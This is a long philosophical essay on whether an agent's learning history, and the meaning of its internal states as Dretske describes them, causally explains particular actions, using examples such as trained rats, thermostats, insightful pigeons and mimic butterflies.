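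The phrase "when they occur" limits Dretske's 1990 formula to what a state of type C does once it occurs, leaving open whether it will occur at all. Training helps explain why the light led to a press at noon, but not why the light came on then.

Dretske could therefore keep his full concession that what C means or indicates in no way explains why one event causes another. Then he would have to accept, as his critics said, that an agent's beliefs do not explain its particular actions through their content. Or he could narrow the concession and say only that C does not act *through* its meaning at noon, while holding that what C indicated during training helps explain the press because it helped produce the link. The second option fits the bomb example better and blocks the argument that used his concession against him. It would not satisfy someone who thinks that the content of a reason must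 itself have an effect when the agent acts, because under this option content affects the press only through the wiring that learning produced.

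## Can past learning be a cause of what happens now?

If Dretske narrows his concession in this way, he has to treat the rat's training, which ended weeks earlier, as a cause of the press at noon. The training can affect the rat now only through the connections it left in the rat's brain. A critic might object that those connections alone cause the press. Two rats with exactly the same connections would respond to the light in the same way, whatever had happened to them before.

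Two equations make this easier to test. Let H be the rat's learning history and W the present wiring of its brain. The wiring depends on the history, and the movement M depends on the internal state C together with the wiring:

W = g(H)

M = f(C, W)

Here g is whatever process turns training into connections between nerve cells, and f is whatever process turns a brain state into a movement. H does not appear in the second equation because past training can affect the movement only through something that is still present when the paw moves.

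### What the wiring screens off

Suppose a physiologist knows that the rat is in state C and knows its wiring. By the second equation, this settles what the rat will do, so the probability of a press is either one or zero. Then she finds out how the experimenter trained the rat. This cannot change her answer, because every history that could have produced this wiring leads to the same movement. So:

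P(M | C, W, H) = P(M | C, W)

In other words, the wiring screens off the history.

Real rats are less regular, but the result allows for some chance. Suppose that noises in the corridor sometimes distract the rat, and let U stand for whatever noise there is at noon. The movement is then f(C, W, U). The equation for the probabilities still holds if, given C and W, the rat's history carries no information about U. W must also stand for every relevant lasting effect of the training. If the training left the rat with a sore paw as well as a link from C to M, and W covered only the link, the history would still carry information about the press, and the equation would fail.

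The critic is right that someone with complete knowledge of the rat's brain would not need its training record to predict the press. The same holds for a trained neural network, where the weights play the role of W. But a past event can be a cause even when we don't need it for prediction. Asbestos can cause a cancer even if, once we know the patient's present state, knowing about the exposure doesn't help us predict the cancer.

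### Changing the history

Putting the first equation into the second gives:

M = f(C, g(H))

Suppose the experimenter had rewarded the rat for pulling a chain. The rat would have had different wiring, and at noon the same light and the same state C would have led it to pull the chain. So a different history would have led to a different movement, even though the wiring screens off the history. These results are compatible because we held the wiring fixed to show that it screens off the history, whereas a different history would have changed the wiring.

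Some things that the wiring screens off are irrelevant to the press. Suppose that after the last training session an assistant wrote "lever" in a notebook. Someone who read the entry could predict what the rat would do at noon, and the wiring screens off the entry just as it screens off the training. But if the assistant had written "chain" by mistake, the rat would still have pressed the lever. Stegmann (2014), in *Causal control and genetic causation*, uses a definition by the philosopher James Woodward that distinguishes the training from the notebook entry. Roughly, X causes Y if there are circumstances in which intervening on X alone would change Y or its probability. The intervention may work through intermediate steps, as long as it affects Y only by changing X. By this definition, the training caused the press but the notebook entry did not.

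If being screened off disqualified the training as a cause, it would disqualify the trigger as well. The light makes the rat press by putting it into state C, so C and the wiring together screen off the light. The signals that reach the muscles a moment later screen off C. David Lewis observes in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that causal chains are dense, so an account of one can go back as far as possible and still leave out links in between. If only unscreened causes counted, we might be unable to name any cause of the press.

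Lewis also points out that an event with a sufficient set of causes at one time has other sufficient sets at later times and perhaps at earlier ones. The state C and the wiring may be enough to cause the press at noon, but the training could still belong to an earlier sufficient set, together with whatever kept the wiring intact and turned on the light.

Many details of the training make no difference to how the rat pressed. If the experimenter had used sugar water instead of food pellets and the rat had ended up with the same wiring, it would have pressed in the same way. Dretske's theory is about a detail that does matter, namely that C indicated the light.

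### The driver's childhood

Lewis's main thesis is that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. In his example, a car crash is caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a blind corner and a drunk driver, among other things. The driver's recklessness, which goes back to his childhood, is also part of the crash's history because it helps explain both his drunkenness and the state of his tire. If one person blames the tire, another the drink and a third the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they may agree about what caused the crash and differ only about which part of its history matters for their purposes.

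On this view, something that happened to a person decades ago can help explain a single event. Dretske's 1990 concession depended on a gap between single events and kinds of event, and Lewis's account also narrows that gap. Lewis holds that we explain a kind of event by giving information about what the causal histories of such events have in common. The same training is in the history of every press the light has produced since, so an explanation of why the light makes this rat press also gives information about the press at noon. The choir's rule about reading music is different, because it had no part in how Anna learned from her aunt.

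Lewis's view remains influential. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) bases a formal definition of explanation on his idea that to explain an event is to summarize its causal history. But a critic can accept all this and still feel that citing the training answers the wrong question about the press.

### One event, several questions

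Dretske had worked on this problem long before he wrote about behavior. In "Contrastive Statements" (1972), he discussed a man called Clyde, who will inherit money if he marries in time. Clyde chooses Bertha, an archaeologist whose work keeps her away for most of the year, because he would rather live alone. The inheritance is a good answer to the question of why Clyde *married* Bertha, but a bad one to the question of why he married *Bertha*, since any other wife would also have brought him the money. Both questions are about the same wedding, but the stressed word changes what we compare it with.

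A thermostat shows how this applies to triggers and histories. Suppose an electrician could have connected it either to the furnace or to the garage door:

| | The wires run to the furnace | The wires run to the garage door |
|---|---|---|
| **The temperature drops** | The furnace comes on | The garage door opens |
| **The temperature does not drop** | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

This evening the temperature drops and the furnace comes on. Someone may ask why it came on now rather than an hour ago. The answer is the drop in temperature, since the wires already ran to the furnace an hour ago. Someone else may ask why the furnace came on rather than the garage door opening. The answer is the electrician's work, since the temperature would have dropped however the wires were run. Both people are asking about the same event.

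Someone who asks only why the furnace came on has not chosen either comparison. The furnace comes on in just one of the four cases, since it needs both the drop in temperature and the right wiring. It would be a mistake to ask how much each contributed, because the wiring makes no difference on a warm evening.

Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives an example with the same structure, a famine in India. A peasant there may blame the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than another, and the shortage of stored food may explain why it struck India rather than another country.

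A critic could reply that these comparisons affect only what we find worth mentioning, and that the trigger is the only real cause. But causal claims seem to depend on contrasts too. In *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, Hitchcock notes that philosophers had studied contrast in causal claims almost entirely separately from contrast in why-questions, and he offers a single account of both. In any case, the electrician's work passes Woodward's test for a cause, just as the drop in temperature does.

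### When an agent has learned more than one response

Learning does not always explain why someone did one thing rather than another. Suppose that when the light was on, the experimenter rewarded the rat equally for pressing the lever and for pulling the chain. At noon the rat presses the lever. Its training with the lever is a cause of the press but hardly explains why it pressed the lever rather than pulling the chain.

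Lewis's account of contrast gives the wrong answer here. He says that someone who asks "Why this rather than that?" wants information about the history of what happened that would not also have applied to the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains does not answer the question, because it would have been part of the history of a visit to Oxford too. Lipton objects that if Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition, since it would not have caused a visit to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash instead.

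To explain why one thing happened rather than another, Lipton proposes that we look for a cause of the first that has no counterpart for the second. This gives the right answer about the rat, since its training with the chain is a counterpart of its training with the lever. It also limits what learning can explain about people. Lilian, the pupil who raised her hand, has probably also learned that calling out gets the teacher's attention. If so, what she learned about raised hands does not by itself explain why she raised her hand rather than calling out. The explanation may be that she also learned that calling out annoys the teacher, or that she just didn't want to interrupt. This situation is common, because adults know many ways to get most of what they want.

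Chance limits such explanations in another way. Take the rat that presses only four times out of five, and suppose that nothing in its brain or surroundings determines which times. Lewis would say that we can still explain why it pressed at noon, because the press has a causal history that includes both the light and the training. But we cannot explain why it pressed rather than sitting still, because the history would have been the same if it had sat still. The light doesn't explain that any more than the training does, so a critic who rejects the training as an explanation for this reason would have to reject the light too.

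### Why the wiring counts and the Big Bang does not

Learning is trivially relevant to an action if everything that led up to the action counts as relevant. Lewis includes the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother in the causal history of the crash, and the Big Bang presumably belongs to the causal history of every event. If the rat's training explains the press only in the sense that the Big Bang does, Dretske has gained very little.

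Lewis leaves the choice among causes to people's interests. *Causal selection in context* (2025) describes accounts by C. Kenneth Waters and Woodward in which the choice can also be based on properties that causal relationships have to different degrees, such as specificity. As Stegmann explains Woodward's sense of the term, a cause is specific if many of its possible states lead to different states of the effect and not too many lead to the same one. A radio's tuning dial is a specific cause of which station we hear, because different positions bring in different stations. A power cut would also affect what we hear, but only by silencing the radio.

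Stegmann discusses how a cell copies its DNA. The existing strand serves as a template for the new one, and an enzyme called a polymerase helps to attach each new piece. The template and the polymerase are both causes of the new strand. But changing one base (a chemical "letter" of DNA) in the template changes the matching base in the new strand, while removing the polymerase just stops the copying.

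The rat's wiring resembles the template, because with other wiring the light could have made the rat pull a chain, turn a wheel or do nothing. The press also depended on the Big Bang, but without the Big Bang there would have been no rat either. A slightly different early universe might have led to a different movement at noon, but whether the rat pressed, pulled or turned would not have varied in any orderly way with the state of that universe. Nearly all the variations would presumably have left no rat.

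Specificity also depends on which alternatives we consider. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, in *Measuring causal specificity*, measure it with information theory and argue that it is well defined only when each state of the cause has a probability. Suppose a laboratory gives its rats four kinds of training equally often, and each leads to a different movement when the light comes on. Varying the training then makes a difference of two bits to the movement, since log₂ 4 = 2. For a rat with fixed training, a light that is on half the time makes a difference of one bit. The Big Bang was the same for all these rats, so it makes a difference of zero bits.

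If every rat in the laboratory was rewarded for pressing the lever, the training does not explain why one rat pressed it when the others did not. The same seems true of people. If everyone in Lilian's class learned to raise their hands, her learning would not explain why she raised hers when the others did not. But it might explain to a visitor from a school where pupils stand up to speak why she raised her hand instead of standing.

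Biologists draw a distinction that comes close to Dretske's. Calcott's *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (2017) describes how a simple switch, such as the presence of a protein, can start the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call the protein a permissive cause of this development, as opposed to an instructive one. Calcott examines Woodward's suggestion that specificity can clarify the difference. The light in the rat's cage is like the protein, since it is either on or off, and the wiring determines what follows. But some triggers are highly specific causes of their effects, such as the hand that controls where a cursor goes by moving a computer mouse. Specificity therefore gives us a reason to mention the wiring, and the learning behind it, but does not show that they are always more important than the trigger.

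### Do dispositions do any work?

A critic might instead deny that the disposition produced by learning causes the action. Suppose training gives a rat a disposition to press a lever when a light comes on. If the disposition does not help cause the press, the training cannot help cause the press by producing the disposition. Some philosophers deny that fragility causes anything, even though we say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

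McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls their main argument the "no work" argument. She takes it from a 1982 paper by Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, and finds a similar one in Kim. Applied to fragility, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A fragile glass has some property, such as the way its molecules bond, that makes it break when something strikes it. This property is the basis of its fragility.
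2. The basis is distinct from the fragility.
3. When something strikes the glass, the basis is enough to make it break.
4. If some properties are enough to produce an effect, no other property helps to cause it.
5. So fragility does not help to cause the breaking.

The second premise is plausible because things can have the same disposition but different bases for it. Wine glasses and eggshells are both fragile but made of different materials. The third premise looks hard to deny, so McKitrick focuses her own reply on the fourth.

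McKitrick adapts an example from Stephen Yablo in which someone is posting parcels with a limit of 20 pounds. A crude scale shows only whether a parcel is over the limit, and it indicates that a 21-pound parcel is too heavy. The parcel's weighing 21 pounds was enough to produce this result, so the fourth premise implies that its weighing over 20 pounds had nothing to do with the result. That is hard to believe, since weighing over 20 pounds is exactly what the scale detects. McKitrick concludes that both properties can be causally effective, and that there is no reason to treat closely related properties as competing causes.

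A defender of the argument could point out that anything that weighs 21 pounds must weigh over 20, while a molecular structure may make something fragile only given the laws of nature. The scale example is therefore not a perfect parallel, but it still shows that the fourth premise, which the argument depends on, is too strong as it stands.

The answer to the question about learning may not depend on who is right. Lewis considers two people who are immune to smallpox, one because he has antibodies and the other because he has dormant antibody-makers. If immunity is just the property of having some basis or other, Lewis thinks it is "causally impotent". But he points out that the first man's antibodies are real and protect him, whichever property we call his immunity. Similarly, the rat's training changed the connections in its brain, and those connections helped to move its paw. The "no work"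 argument cannot rule out this causal chain, because it relies on the assumption that the basis of a disposition is a cause.

Mentioning a disposition also gives some information. In a play by Molière, a doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Lewis agrees that this is not very informative, but says it rules out the possibility that opium is inert and dealers secretly give a real sleeping drug to anyone who takes it. Similarly, saying that the rat pressed because it was disposed to press in the light rules out that somebody pushed its paw. We learn more from the rat's training, which explains how it came to have that disposition.

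### Causes that are not reasons

The critics can accept that learning helps cause a particular action and still object that we don't cite it when we give someone's reasons. The driver's childhood helped cause the crash, but it was not his reason for anything he did that night. He may have driven because he wanted to get home. Ludwig says that explaining an action by the agent's reasons identifies causes and also shows what could be said for the action from the agent's point of view. Something can cause an action without showing this.

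Suppose a dog bit Maria when she was three. She doesn't remember it, but she has been afraid of dogs ever since, and today she crosses the road when she sees one coming. The bite is a cause of her crossing, and a fairly good one to mention by this section's standards, because it helps explain why she crossed rather than stopping to pat the dog. But her reason for crossing is that she thinks the dog might bite her and doesn't want it to. Her sister Elena has never been bitten, but their mother frightened her with stories about dogs. Elena crosses for the same reason as Maria, despite their different histories.

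This gives screening off a better use than the critic's earlier one. If the sisters now have the same beliefs and fears, it seems we can know their reasons by knowing these, without knowing how they acquired them. But screening off does not show that Maria's childhood had no effect on what she did today.

Dretske could answer that the two histories have something in common, and that we convey only this when we mention a belief. Lewis allows explanations to be this abstract. When he says that we have lungs because they keep us alive, he means only that they were produced by some process that tends to produce life-sustaining organs. Perhaps someone who says "she thought the dog might bite" likewise conveys that some state came to control her movements because of what it indicated, without describing how this happened. But Dretske would have to defend this claim about what beliefs are and what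 we convey by mentioning them separately, because someone could accept that Maria's childhood helped to cause her crossing and still deny that her reason had anything to do with her childhood.

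## Can past learning explain an action never performed before?

A dog bit Maria when she was three, and she has often crossed the road to avoid dogs since. One afternoon, on a riverbank, she sees a dog coming and steps into a moored rowing boat to wait until it passes, something she has never done before. The bite is still one of the causes of her action. But on Dretske's theory, learning recruits an internal state C to cause a certain movement M, and nothing in Maria's past recruited any of her internal states to cause stepping into boats.

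How common new actions are depends on how finely we describe behavior. The psychologist Robert Epstein points out in *Bringing Cognition and Creativity into the Behavioral Laboratory* (1986) that we never do exactly the same thing twice, so if we look closely enough, all behavior is new. A rat presses a lever sometimes with one paw and sometimes with the other, and no two presses have the same force. Dretske can treat all these presses as one type of movement, pressing the lever. Perhaps he could also treat crossing the road and stepping into a boat as one type, getting out of a dog's way. If this kind of grouping worked for every belief, new actions would not be a special problem.

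### The insult

Ludwig argues that it does not work, because of what he calls the plasticity of behavior. Suppose I believe that you have insulted me. If I am timid or good-natured, I may do nothing. If I have a quick temper, I may insult you back, hit you, or plot to embarrass you in public. Next week the same belief may lead me to do something else. What I do depends on my other beliefs, my desires, and my habits, so someone who knows only that I believe you have insulted me can't predict my behavior.

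A retort, a blow and a plot differ more than the various ways of tying a shoelace, which are all ways of doing one thing. Ludwig thinks that however broadly we classify behavior, a belief produces behavior of a given type only in combination with other beliefs and desires. If we defined the type as "whatever a belief with this content causes", it would make no sense to say that learning recruited the belief to cause behavior of that type.

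On Dretske's theory, C gets its content by being recruited to cause M, so its content can help explain only why C causes M. Ludwig says that if C later causes a different movement, M′, C's content will be "utterly irrelevant" to explaining why. Most behavior that people explain by citing beliefs seems to involve movements that those beliefs weren't recruited to cause.

Whether Ludwig's "utterly irrelevant" is right about a particular new action depends on whether the action uses links the agent already had. Recruitment changes only the connection between C and M. If C now produces M′ by a different route, that connection plays no part, just as the rat's training does not explain a press produced by an implanted wire. The phrase may still sound too strong, because things often have effects beyond the one they were made for. If a locksmith cuts a key for the front door and the shed has the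 same lock, his work also helps explain why the key opens the shed. But that case differs from recruitment because cutting changes the key itself.

### Recruiting a state for a role

Ludwig considers an obvious repair. Dretske could say that learning recruits C to play a role in producing behavior, and the movement C causes depends on what other states are present. My belief that you insulted me might then produce a retort if I am angry and bold, a plot if I am angry and cautious, and nothing if I don't care what you think. Citing the belief would explain why I am organized so that C causes this movement when it occurs with these other states.

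It is hard to see how rewards could set up such a role. Food strengthens the link between a state and a movement the rat has just made, but a role also covers movements the rat has never made. Suppose the effect of C depends on only twenty other states, each present or absent. These states have 2²⁰ possible combinations, more than a million, and rewards can have followed only the few that have occurred.

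Ludwig's own argument is about desire, which Dretske identified with a tendency to form links between states and movements. After the repair, a desire would have to be a tendency for C to acquire the right role, which depends on what C indicates in the outside world. But this tendency is a state of the animal that responds only to stimuli at its body, such as the taste of food, and these stimuli are rewarding regardless of what C indicates. Ludwig finds it puzzling how such a tendency could match C's role to C's content.

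This argument may prove too much, because it seems to apply to the trained rat as well. The rat's brain could not check what C indicated, but food still strengthened the right link because the food depended on the light. The surroundings can match states to movements this way, but only one link at a time, so the number of combinations is the more serious problem.

The philosopher Andrew Melnyk also objected that Dretske's account could not be extended to new behavior. In *How Reasons Explain Behaviour*, Dretske (1996) admitted that he had not extended it but denied that this was impossible. He added that chapter 6 of *Explaining Behavior*, "The Interactive Nature of Reasons", was about this. The insult example does call for some account of how reasons interact. But if the chapter had fully explained new behavior, Dretske would not have needed to admit that he had not extended the theory.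 His reply is best understood as saying that the theory has room for an explanation of how separately learned links can produce behavior that has never been rewarded.

Ruth Millikan, who explains mental content by evolutionary history, offers an analogy in *A Bet With Peacocke* (2021). One identical twin plays the violin and has calluses on the fingertips of the left hand, while the other plays the clarinet and has a callus on the right thumb. The calluses are in different places, but each protects the tissue under it from rubbing, as calluses did for the twins' ancestors. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can use an old rule connecting dances to places to send other bees somewhere no bee has found nectar before.

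In the same spirit, we might say that the role of my belief is to cause whatever would serve my desires if you really had insulted me. This description covers both the retort and the plot, and it avoids the emptiness that Ludwig warned about, because a belief can fail to play this role. But it does not explain how a brain does this, and the history behind Millikan's examples is that of a species. She thinks that explaining a particular human belief requires going back at least to the evolution of our capacities "to learn how to learn".

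Dretske did not want to rely on natural selection here. He distinguished why all his friends drink martinis from why he has only martini drinkers as friends. The way he chooses his friends explains the second but not why any of them drinks martinis. He thought that natural selection likewise explains which animals we find in nature, but not why an individual animal behaves as it does. If he is right, Millikan's approach can't simply fill the gap in his theory. Otherwise, her approach could explain how Maria is able to combine her beliefs, but Maria's own learning would explain only which beliefs were available to combine.

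### Pigeons that combine two skills

An experiment with pigeons shows how much an animal's learning can contribute to an action it has never performed. In 1917 Wolfgang Köhler reported that a chimpanzee had moved a box across a room and jumped from it to reach a banana. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues gave pigeons a similar problem after teaching them the parts of the solution separately (*'Insight' in the pigeon*, 1984).

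The experimenters taught some of the pigeons to push a small box towards a green spot, which they placed at random positions along the wall. In separate sessions they fixed the box to the floor under a toy banana, and the birds learned to climb onto the box and peck the banana. They also left each bird alone with the banana hung out of reach until the bird stopped jumping and flying at it. Then they hung the banana out of reach again, put the box away from it, and removed the green spot. Pushing the box had never brought food while the banana was present.

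The first three birds with this training stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then each rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. Birds with different training did worse:

| What the birds had learned | Number of birds | What they did in the test |
|---|---|---|
| To peck the banana, but not to climb | 2 | Stretched towards the banana, then gave up |
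| To climb and peck, but not to push | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| To climb and peck, and to push without a target | 2 | Pushed the box around the floor; one reached the banana after more than 14 minutes |
| To climb and peck, and to push towards a target | 5 | All reached the banana |

The last row includes a bird that solved the problem only after the experimenters dimmed some bright lights. It also includes a bird that had not learned to stop jumping and flying at the banana, and that kept trying to reach it directly for several minutes before pushing the box. The groups are small, but the differences between them are what we would expect if training matters to the new performance. The reason one pigeon moved the box to the banana while another left it alone is that only the first had learned to push.

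In Dretske's terms, training had set up two links. One led from a state indicating the green spot to pushing the box towards it, and the other from a state indicating the box under the banana to climbing and pecking. The second link worked in the test as it had in training. When the pigeon pushed the box under the banana, it produced the sight that had led it to climb before. Epstein and colleagues call this automatic chaining. Dretske can explain the climb as easily as he explains the rat's lever press, even though the climb was part of a new sequence.

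Pushing the box towards the banana is harder for him to explain, because there was no green spot in the test. A state that indicated the banana now guided the pushing, although no reward had ever linked the two. Epstein and colleagues did not know why the birds pushed towards the banana. But they found that birds trained to push towards the spot pushed towards the banana only if they had also learned to peck it. So both parts of the training helped cause the push, but neither recruited the banana state to cause it. Ludwig is therefore right that recruitment for one movement does not explain a different movement, but the learning history is still relevant.

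The pigeon's present states also explain much of what it did. The experimenters chose the banana's position at random, so a pigeon's training does not explain why it pushed the box to one side of the cage rather than the other. It could see where the banana was, and it adjusted the box's direction as it pushed. Training alone also does not explain when the pigeon stopped pushing, because that depended on it seeing the box under the banana.

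Details of the training can matter a great deal. When Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, repeated the experiment with two birds, one pushed the box around for twenty minutes and never climbed onto it, even though the box was often near the banana. In training, food had arrived as soon as the box reached the target, so the bird may have learned to push until it was fed. The experimenters then delayed the food by two seconds and added periods without a target, when pushing brought no food. After six more sessions, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds. The change in training is a more likely explanation than practice from the first test, because the bird had neither received food nor reached the banana in that test.

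Cook and Fowler tested whether pigeons know what the box is for by training them to push two boxes, only one of which a bird could stand on. Pushing either box had brought the same rewards. In the test the birds pushed both boxes about equally, although only one could help them reach the banana. A person with the same history of rewards who knew that one box was no good for standing on would presumably have chosen the other. The person's belief about the box, unlike the history of rewards for pushing, would guide the new action.

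### Sequences that hang together

Chaining can produce long sequences. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (1987), Epstein describes a pigeon that had learned to peck a toy banana, climb onto a box, open a door, and push a box towards targets. When the box was behind the door and the banana was out of reach, the bird quickly combined all four skills to solve the problem.

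But people's actions often fit together in ways that chaining does not explain. Hilbert argues in *Content, intention, and explanation* that even if Dretske's theory explains individual pieces of behavior, it has trouble explaining extended sequences. In chaining, a sequence is coherent because the animal's internal structure fits the structure of its surroundings. Hilbert thinks other sequences are coherent in a different way, and that some actions make sense only on the assumption that the agent will reach a goal.

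Suppose a woman plans to visit her brother next week and cancels her newspaper today. Canceling it makes sense only because she expects to be away. It doesn't help her get to her brother's house, and it doesn't give her a visual cue to pack. She may have learned long ago how to cancel a newspaper and that papers pile up when nobody is home. But to explain why she cancels it today, we also have to mention her plan, which she may have made this morning.

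Dretske could say that the plan is one of the other states with which her beliefs interact. But he would then need to explain how a state about next week can single out the one thing worth doing now from everything she has learned, and links between indicators and movements don't seem to be enough for this. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) argues that actions done because the agent is aware of reasons for them need a different model of explanation from purposive actions done without such awareness. If that is right, Dretske's model could be wrong for the woman even if it is correct about the pigeons.

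### Monarchs and viceroys

Lockery and Stich also think that Dretske's model works better for animal conditioning than for human belief. Their best example of a good fit is the sea slug *Aplysia*, which withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. If experimenters repeatedly pair activity in one of the siphon's sensory nerve cells with a shock to the tail, that cell comes to produce a stronger withdrawal, but a cell they did not pair with the shock does not. Training strengthens a connection that already existed. This is enough for Dretske, because his theory is about why training strengthened that connection and not another.

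Dretske thought that human beliefs differ from a slug's simple beliefs mainly in number. Lockery and Stich reply that human beliefs are also much more specific. Oedipus believed that Jocasta, who was his mother, would be a good person to marry, but he did not believe that his mother would be. Someone can also believe that a stone is a diamond without being able to tell diamonds from fakes.

They develop the objection with Dretske's butterfly example. Monarch butterflies store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat, and a bird that has eaten a few learns to avoid them. It also avoids viceroys, which look like monarchs but are harmless. Now and then a monarch is harmless too. The bird goes into the same state, C, whenever it sees any of these butterflies, so it is not obvious which of them C represents.

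Dretske's theory seems to imply that the bird's internal state C represents only the foul-tasting monarchs, because they are the ones that made the bird avoid butterflies. Lockery and Stich object that, by the same reasoning, if food follows only some of a rat's presses when the light is on, the rat's state represents only the flashes of light that led to food. But surely the rat learned about the light in general, which is why it keeps pressing when no food comes. If we say instead that C represents everything that sets it off, C can never be mistaken, so it is not much like a belief.

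The bird avoids both kinds of butterfly, so its behavior is the same whether C means "monarch" or "monarch or viceroy." But the difference matters once a belief has to guide a new action. Suppose a collector who has never caught a butterfly needs a monarch and already has a viceroy. If she believes that the butterfly on the fence is a monarch, she will reach for her net. If she believes only that it is a monarch or a viceroy, she will probably take a closer look first. The bird's training could not have given C one of these contents rather than the other, because both kinds of butterfly produced the same state and the same avoidance.

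## Is it a state's meaning that explains, or only what it once indicated?

The bird's bad experiences eating monarchs explain why it also avoids viceroys, whether its internal state C means "monarch" or "monarch or viceroy". So a learning history can explain behavior even when it is unclear what the state means. Dretske also held that C's meaning helps explain what C does, but several philosophers have argued that on his own theory it cannot. If they are right, the bird's beliefs about viceroys don't explain why it avoids them, though its past still does.

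### The circle

Richardson sets out Baker's charge of circularity as two claims that Dretske seems unable to give up:

- C has its meaning because it has come to control a movement.
- C has come to control a movement because of its meaning.

Dretske needs C's meaning to explain why C controls the movement. Otherwise, that meaning would be as irrelevant to the movement as the meaning of the soprano's words is to the shattering of the glass. But his account of functions also makes C's meaning depend on that control. C means that the light is on only once it has the function of indicating the light, and it gets this function when training recruits it to cause pressing. So C would already have to mean that the light is on before training could give it that meaning.

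Baker finds that Dretske, when he is careful, says that C means F because it has the *function* of indicating F, but that he sometimes writes as if indicating F were enough. The looser wording removes the circularity, since C indicated the light before training began. But it also makes error impossible, because indication cannot be false.

Dretske insisted that C gets its function and its control over the movement simultaneously. Richardson doubts that training could recruit a state because of a property the state lacks until it is recruited.

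Learning usually takes many trials, so C may already have its new function while its link to pressing is still getting stronger. Even then, the link grows because of what C indicates, and C's function can't replace that in the explanation. Suppose that by the twentieth trial C already causes some presses, and that reflections from a window then start putting the rat into C while the light is off. C keeps its function, but many presses now bring no food, and the link will probably weaken.

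### Ludwig's five steps

Ludwig gives a version of the charge that does not depend on timing. If "C represents F" is a good answer to the question "Why does C cause M?", we should be able to replace it with Dretske's definition and still have a good answer. As Ludwig states the definition, C represents F if and only if C came to cause some bodily movement because it indicated F. He uses letters for four facts:

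A = C causes M

B = C causes some bodily movement

D = C indicated F

E = B because D

The argument then runs:

1. Whatever explains A also explains B.
2. E explains A, according to Dretske's theory.
3. So E explains B.
4. E is the fact that D explains B.
5. So the fact that D explains B explains B.

Ludwig calls the conclusion nonsense. If it were true, D would explain B, so the explanation of B would be D itself. He argues that the fact that one thing explains another is not part of the explanation.

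The first premise is plausible because C cannot cause M without causing some movement. But an explanation of why C causes M need not explain why C causes some movement. In Dretske's 1972 example, Clyde's wish to live alone explains why he married Bertha, whose work keeps her away. It does not explain why he married somebody, though he could not have married Bertha without doing so. Similarly, that food followed presses and not chain pulls explains why C causes pressing, but not why it causes any movement at all.

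So the first premise is false as a general rule, but Ludwig could do without it. He could include the particular movement M in the definition, so that C represents F if and only if C came to cause M because it indicated F. Dretske's theory would then directly imply that A is explained by the fact that D explains A. This sounds just as odd, and the argument would then depend on whether it really is nonsense.

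Suppose someone on a beach asks why there is a hollow in the sand, and a friend says that it's a footprint. This is a good answer because a footprint is a hollow that a foot has made, so the friend is telling the questioner that a foot caused the hollow. But being a footprint did nothing to produce the hollow, since it wasn't a footprint until the foot had made it.

### Meaning as a pointer

Dretske defends meaning in a similar way in his 1991 answer to Ludwig. He grants that C's meaning did not cause C to control M, but argues that a state's meaning points to the earlier facts that explain the behavior.

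Ludwig finds it mysterious why we would then mention meaning at all, when we could mention what C used to indicate. A fair reply is that during training C indicated both that the light was on and that the rat's eyes were open. The food depended on the light and not on the eyes, so saying that C represents the light tells us which condition mattered. We can also say this without knowing when or how the rat was trained, just as the friend on the beach need not know whose foot it was.

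Ludwig's other complaint is harder to answer. If meaning only points to causes, then reasons are not causally relevant to behavior, whether as structuring causes or in any other way, yet Dretske had set out to show that they are. He wrote in 1989 that if beliefs and desires were not causally relevant, he would "fail to see why it would be worth having them". In 2004 he still counted facts about what a state represents among the causes of behavior, which the pointer reply does not allow.

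Bij de Weg argues in *Dretske and the causality of reasons* that Dretske set the wrong standard, because a reason can help explain an action without being causally relevant to it. In his example, he is about to cycle to a friend's house when his wife asks him to post a letter. If he is later asked why he posted it, he can say that he was on his way to his friend. He thinks this is a relevant reason, but that his wife's request was the causally effective one. But his planned trip also looks like a cause, since by his own account she would not have asked him if he had not been going out. The example therefore does not show that a reason can explain an action without causing it.

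Ludwig also considers a simpler definition, on which C represents F if and only if C indicated F in the past. Meaning would then be what the training depended on. But almost anything that has lasted has indicated something, so tree rings and old fence posts would have representational content too. Dretske avoids this result by requiring that what C indicated explain what C does, but Ludwig thinks this requirement makes meaning unfit to explain behavior.

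### A state on standby

Richardson accepts Baker's argument but thinks Dretske can escape it by letting states have functions before they control any movement. Suppose an animal's brain recruits states simply because they carry information, which is often worth having. Richardson says such a state has a *standby function*, which is to indicate F and remain available until the animal needs information about F. Until then, the state is not connected to any movement. Since it already represents F, its meaning could explain why learning later connects it to a movement.

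A state on standby causes no movement, so something else has to distinguish it from a mere indicator. Richardson appeals to brain development. Newborn babies have far more connections between nerve cells than they will keep. Connections that often carry signals from the senses become stable, and those that never carry them disappear. He takes this as evidence that the connections have a function, since the brain eliminates the ones that don't perform it.

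Richardson uses the example of a sloth to answer the objection that a state on standby has its meaning only because it could later control a movement, which would bring back Baker's circle. Tree frogs have startled the sloth several times, and its brain keeps a state that indicates them, although the sloth has no use for the information. Richardson thinks this state represents tree frogs even if it never affects what the sloth does.

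In his 1991 reply to Baker, Dretske also proposed two levels of recruitment. Richardson thinks this version failed because Dretske still held that C gets its meaning by coming to control a movement. Richardson gives up that claim and so avoids the circularity as Baker described it.

It is less clear that meaning explains anything in his account. He holds that some learning connects a state to a movement because the state already has the function of indicating something. But the rat's food would strengthen the link to pressing from any suitable state that reliably occurred with the light, whether or not the state already had such a function. If a state had the function of indicating the light but no longer indicated it, the function would not help the state become a cause of pressing.

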